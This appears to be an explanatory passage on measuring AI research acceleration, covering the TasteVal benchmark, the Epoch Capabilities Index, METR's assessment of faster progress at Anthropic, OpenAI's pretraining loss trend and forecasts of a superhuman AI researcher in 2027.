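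*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI chooses experiments separately from how well it codes. The tested model proposes experiments and interprets the results but writes no code. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiments on one H100 chip. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and each attempt may use up to 40 hours of chip time.

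Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding model and the same limits. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. If an expert reaches a score after 20 hours of chip time and a model reaches it after 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts did on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead could be small. Multipliers had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

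However, the quality of the final results did not start improving faster. Measured against the experts' final scores, the models' scores doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The faster trend matters more if chips are the bottleneck in a company's research, but the slower one may be a better guide if progress depends on finding solutions that nobody has reached.

The benchmark's designers supply the problems, and they chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence that some judgment is improving, but not the judgment needed to decide which problem deserves a year's work. But when Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model, its median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. The earlier date assumes that the trend continues and also holds for research inside AI companies.

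### Pooling many benchmarks into one index

A capability index offers a way to track progress without timing any people. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, even for models that took different tests. A simplified version gives each model an ability a and each test a difficulty d, then chooses the values that best fit the results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

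Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one. A newer model scores 90% and 50%. Both tests put the newer model 2.2 units ahead. If a third model scores 90% on the hard test, it is another 2.2 units ahead, even though the easy test is close to saturation. Researchers can therefore extend the scale by adding harder tests, and combining tests reduces the influence of any one flawed benchmark.

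Unlike task length, the index has no unit that people can interpret. Forecasters can argue about whether an AI's ability to do a month-long task is dangerous, but a score of 160 has no meaning outside the index. The two steps of 2.2 units are also equal only because of the formula.

Most tests have answers that are easy to check, and pooling the tests can't correct that shared bias. The choice of tests also affects the trend. Epoch AI found that progress on other measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but it did not find a speedup on an index built only from WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions.

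### Has progress at Anthropic doubled in speed?

METR based its best-known estimate of faster progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. METR investigated Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, using internal data and interviews. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that AECI rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward.

METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark progress has accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's central estimate is plausible but far from certain, since the lowest of these estimates would mean hardly any acceleration.

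The cause of the speedup is harder to establish than the speedup itself. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks independently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

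Some commentators read the public data differently. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, when coding agents were too weak to explain the speedup. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, which might be the same change in training methods arriving later. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) suggests a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

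These explanations are reasonable for the start of the acceleration, and METR also thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. The cause matters for forecasts because a new training method could raise the rate of progress once and leave it there, while AI that improves AI research should keep raising it. One year of noisy data is too little to tell the two apart.

### What pretraining loss can and can't show

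OpenAI's record of pretraining loss suggests an even larger speedup. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes 13 OpenAI models tested on a fixed sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

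Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. If these are natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity went from 2% to 14%, but that isn't the same as a sevenfold increase in useful ability.

The earlier rate may also be a poor baseline. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once. On this account, much of the recent fall in loss is delayed progress. Averaged over the roughly four years since GPT-3.5, loss fell by about 0.047 a year, only twice the earlier rate.

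Developers can measure loss while a model is still training, so it could serve as an early warning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers use it to set shared limits on progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for one of the measures used to set such limits.

But loss doesn't capture anything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit based on loss alone would have missed that gain, and would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning.

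ECI and METR's own index, MCI, show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss, and this disagreement is still unexplained. METR hypothesized on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### Two expectations for 2027

The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

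| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in software speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of their own speedup | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate for Anthropic | February 2027 |

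None of the first four methods extends the trend in task length. The earliest date, February in the last row, warrants the most caution because it comes from unusually fast simulations. Lifland and colleagues kept only simulations in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given that less than a 4% chance. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of only 1.3 times, in which case AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times.

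The group's earlier record also gives some reason for doubt. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, their 2025 scenario. They later raised this to about 75%. They now think METR's estimate puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of that scenario. Both claims can be true because they compare different quantities, but the later one depends heavily on one redacted investigation.

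Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck in METR's findings and calculates that, on a simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away. Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. For these forecasts to be right, AI must either learn enough judgment from work that can be checked or make experiments take so few resources that it needs less judgment.

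Some people see judgment as a separate bottleneck because reinforcement learning, which suits coding and mathematics, is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. This view implies that in 2027 models will keep finishing longer coding tasks while people still decide what to study. Progress would then speed up by less than would be expected from the coding trend.

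Results on TasteVal favor the first view for experiments with quick feedback, while results on METR's judgment tasks favor the second for work without it. New models' results on the judgment tasks could help settle the question during 2027. The case for a separate bottleneck will be much weaker if METR's researchers start using evaluations designed by AI. If they still find no such evaluations useful after horizons have doubled two or three more times, forecasts based on checkable tasks will have been too early.
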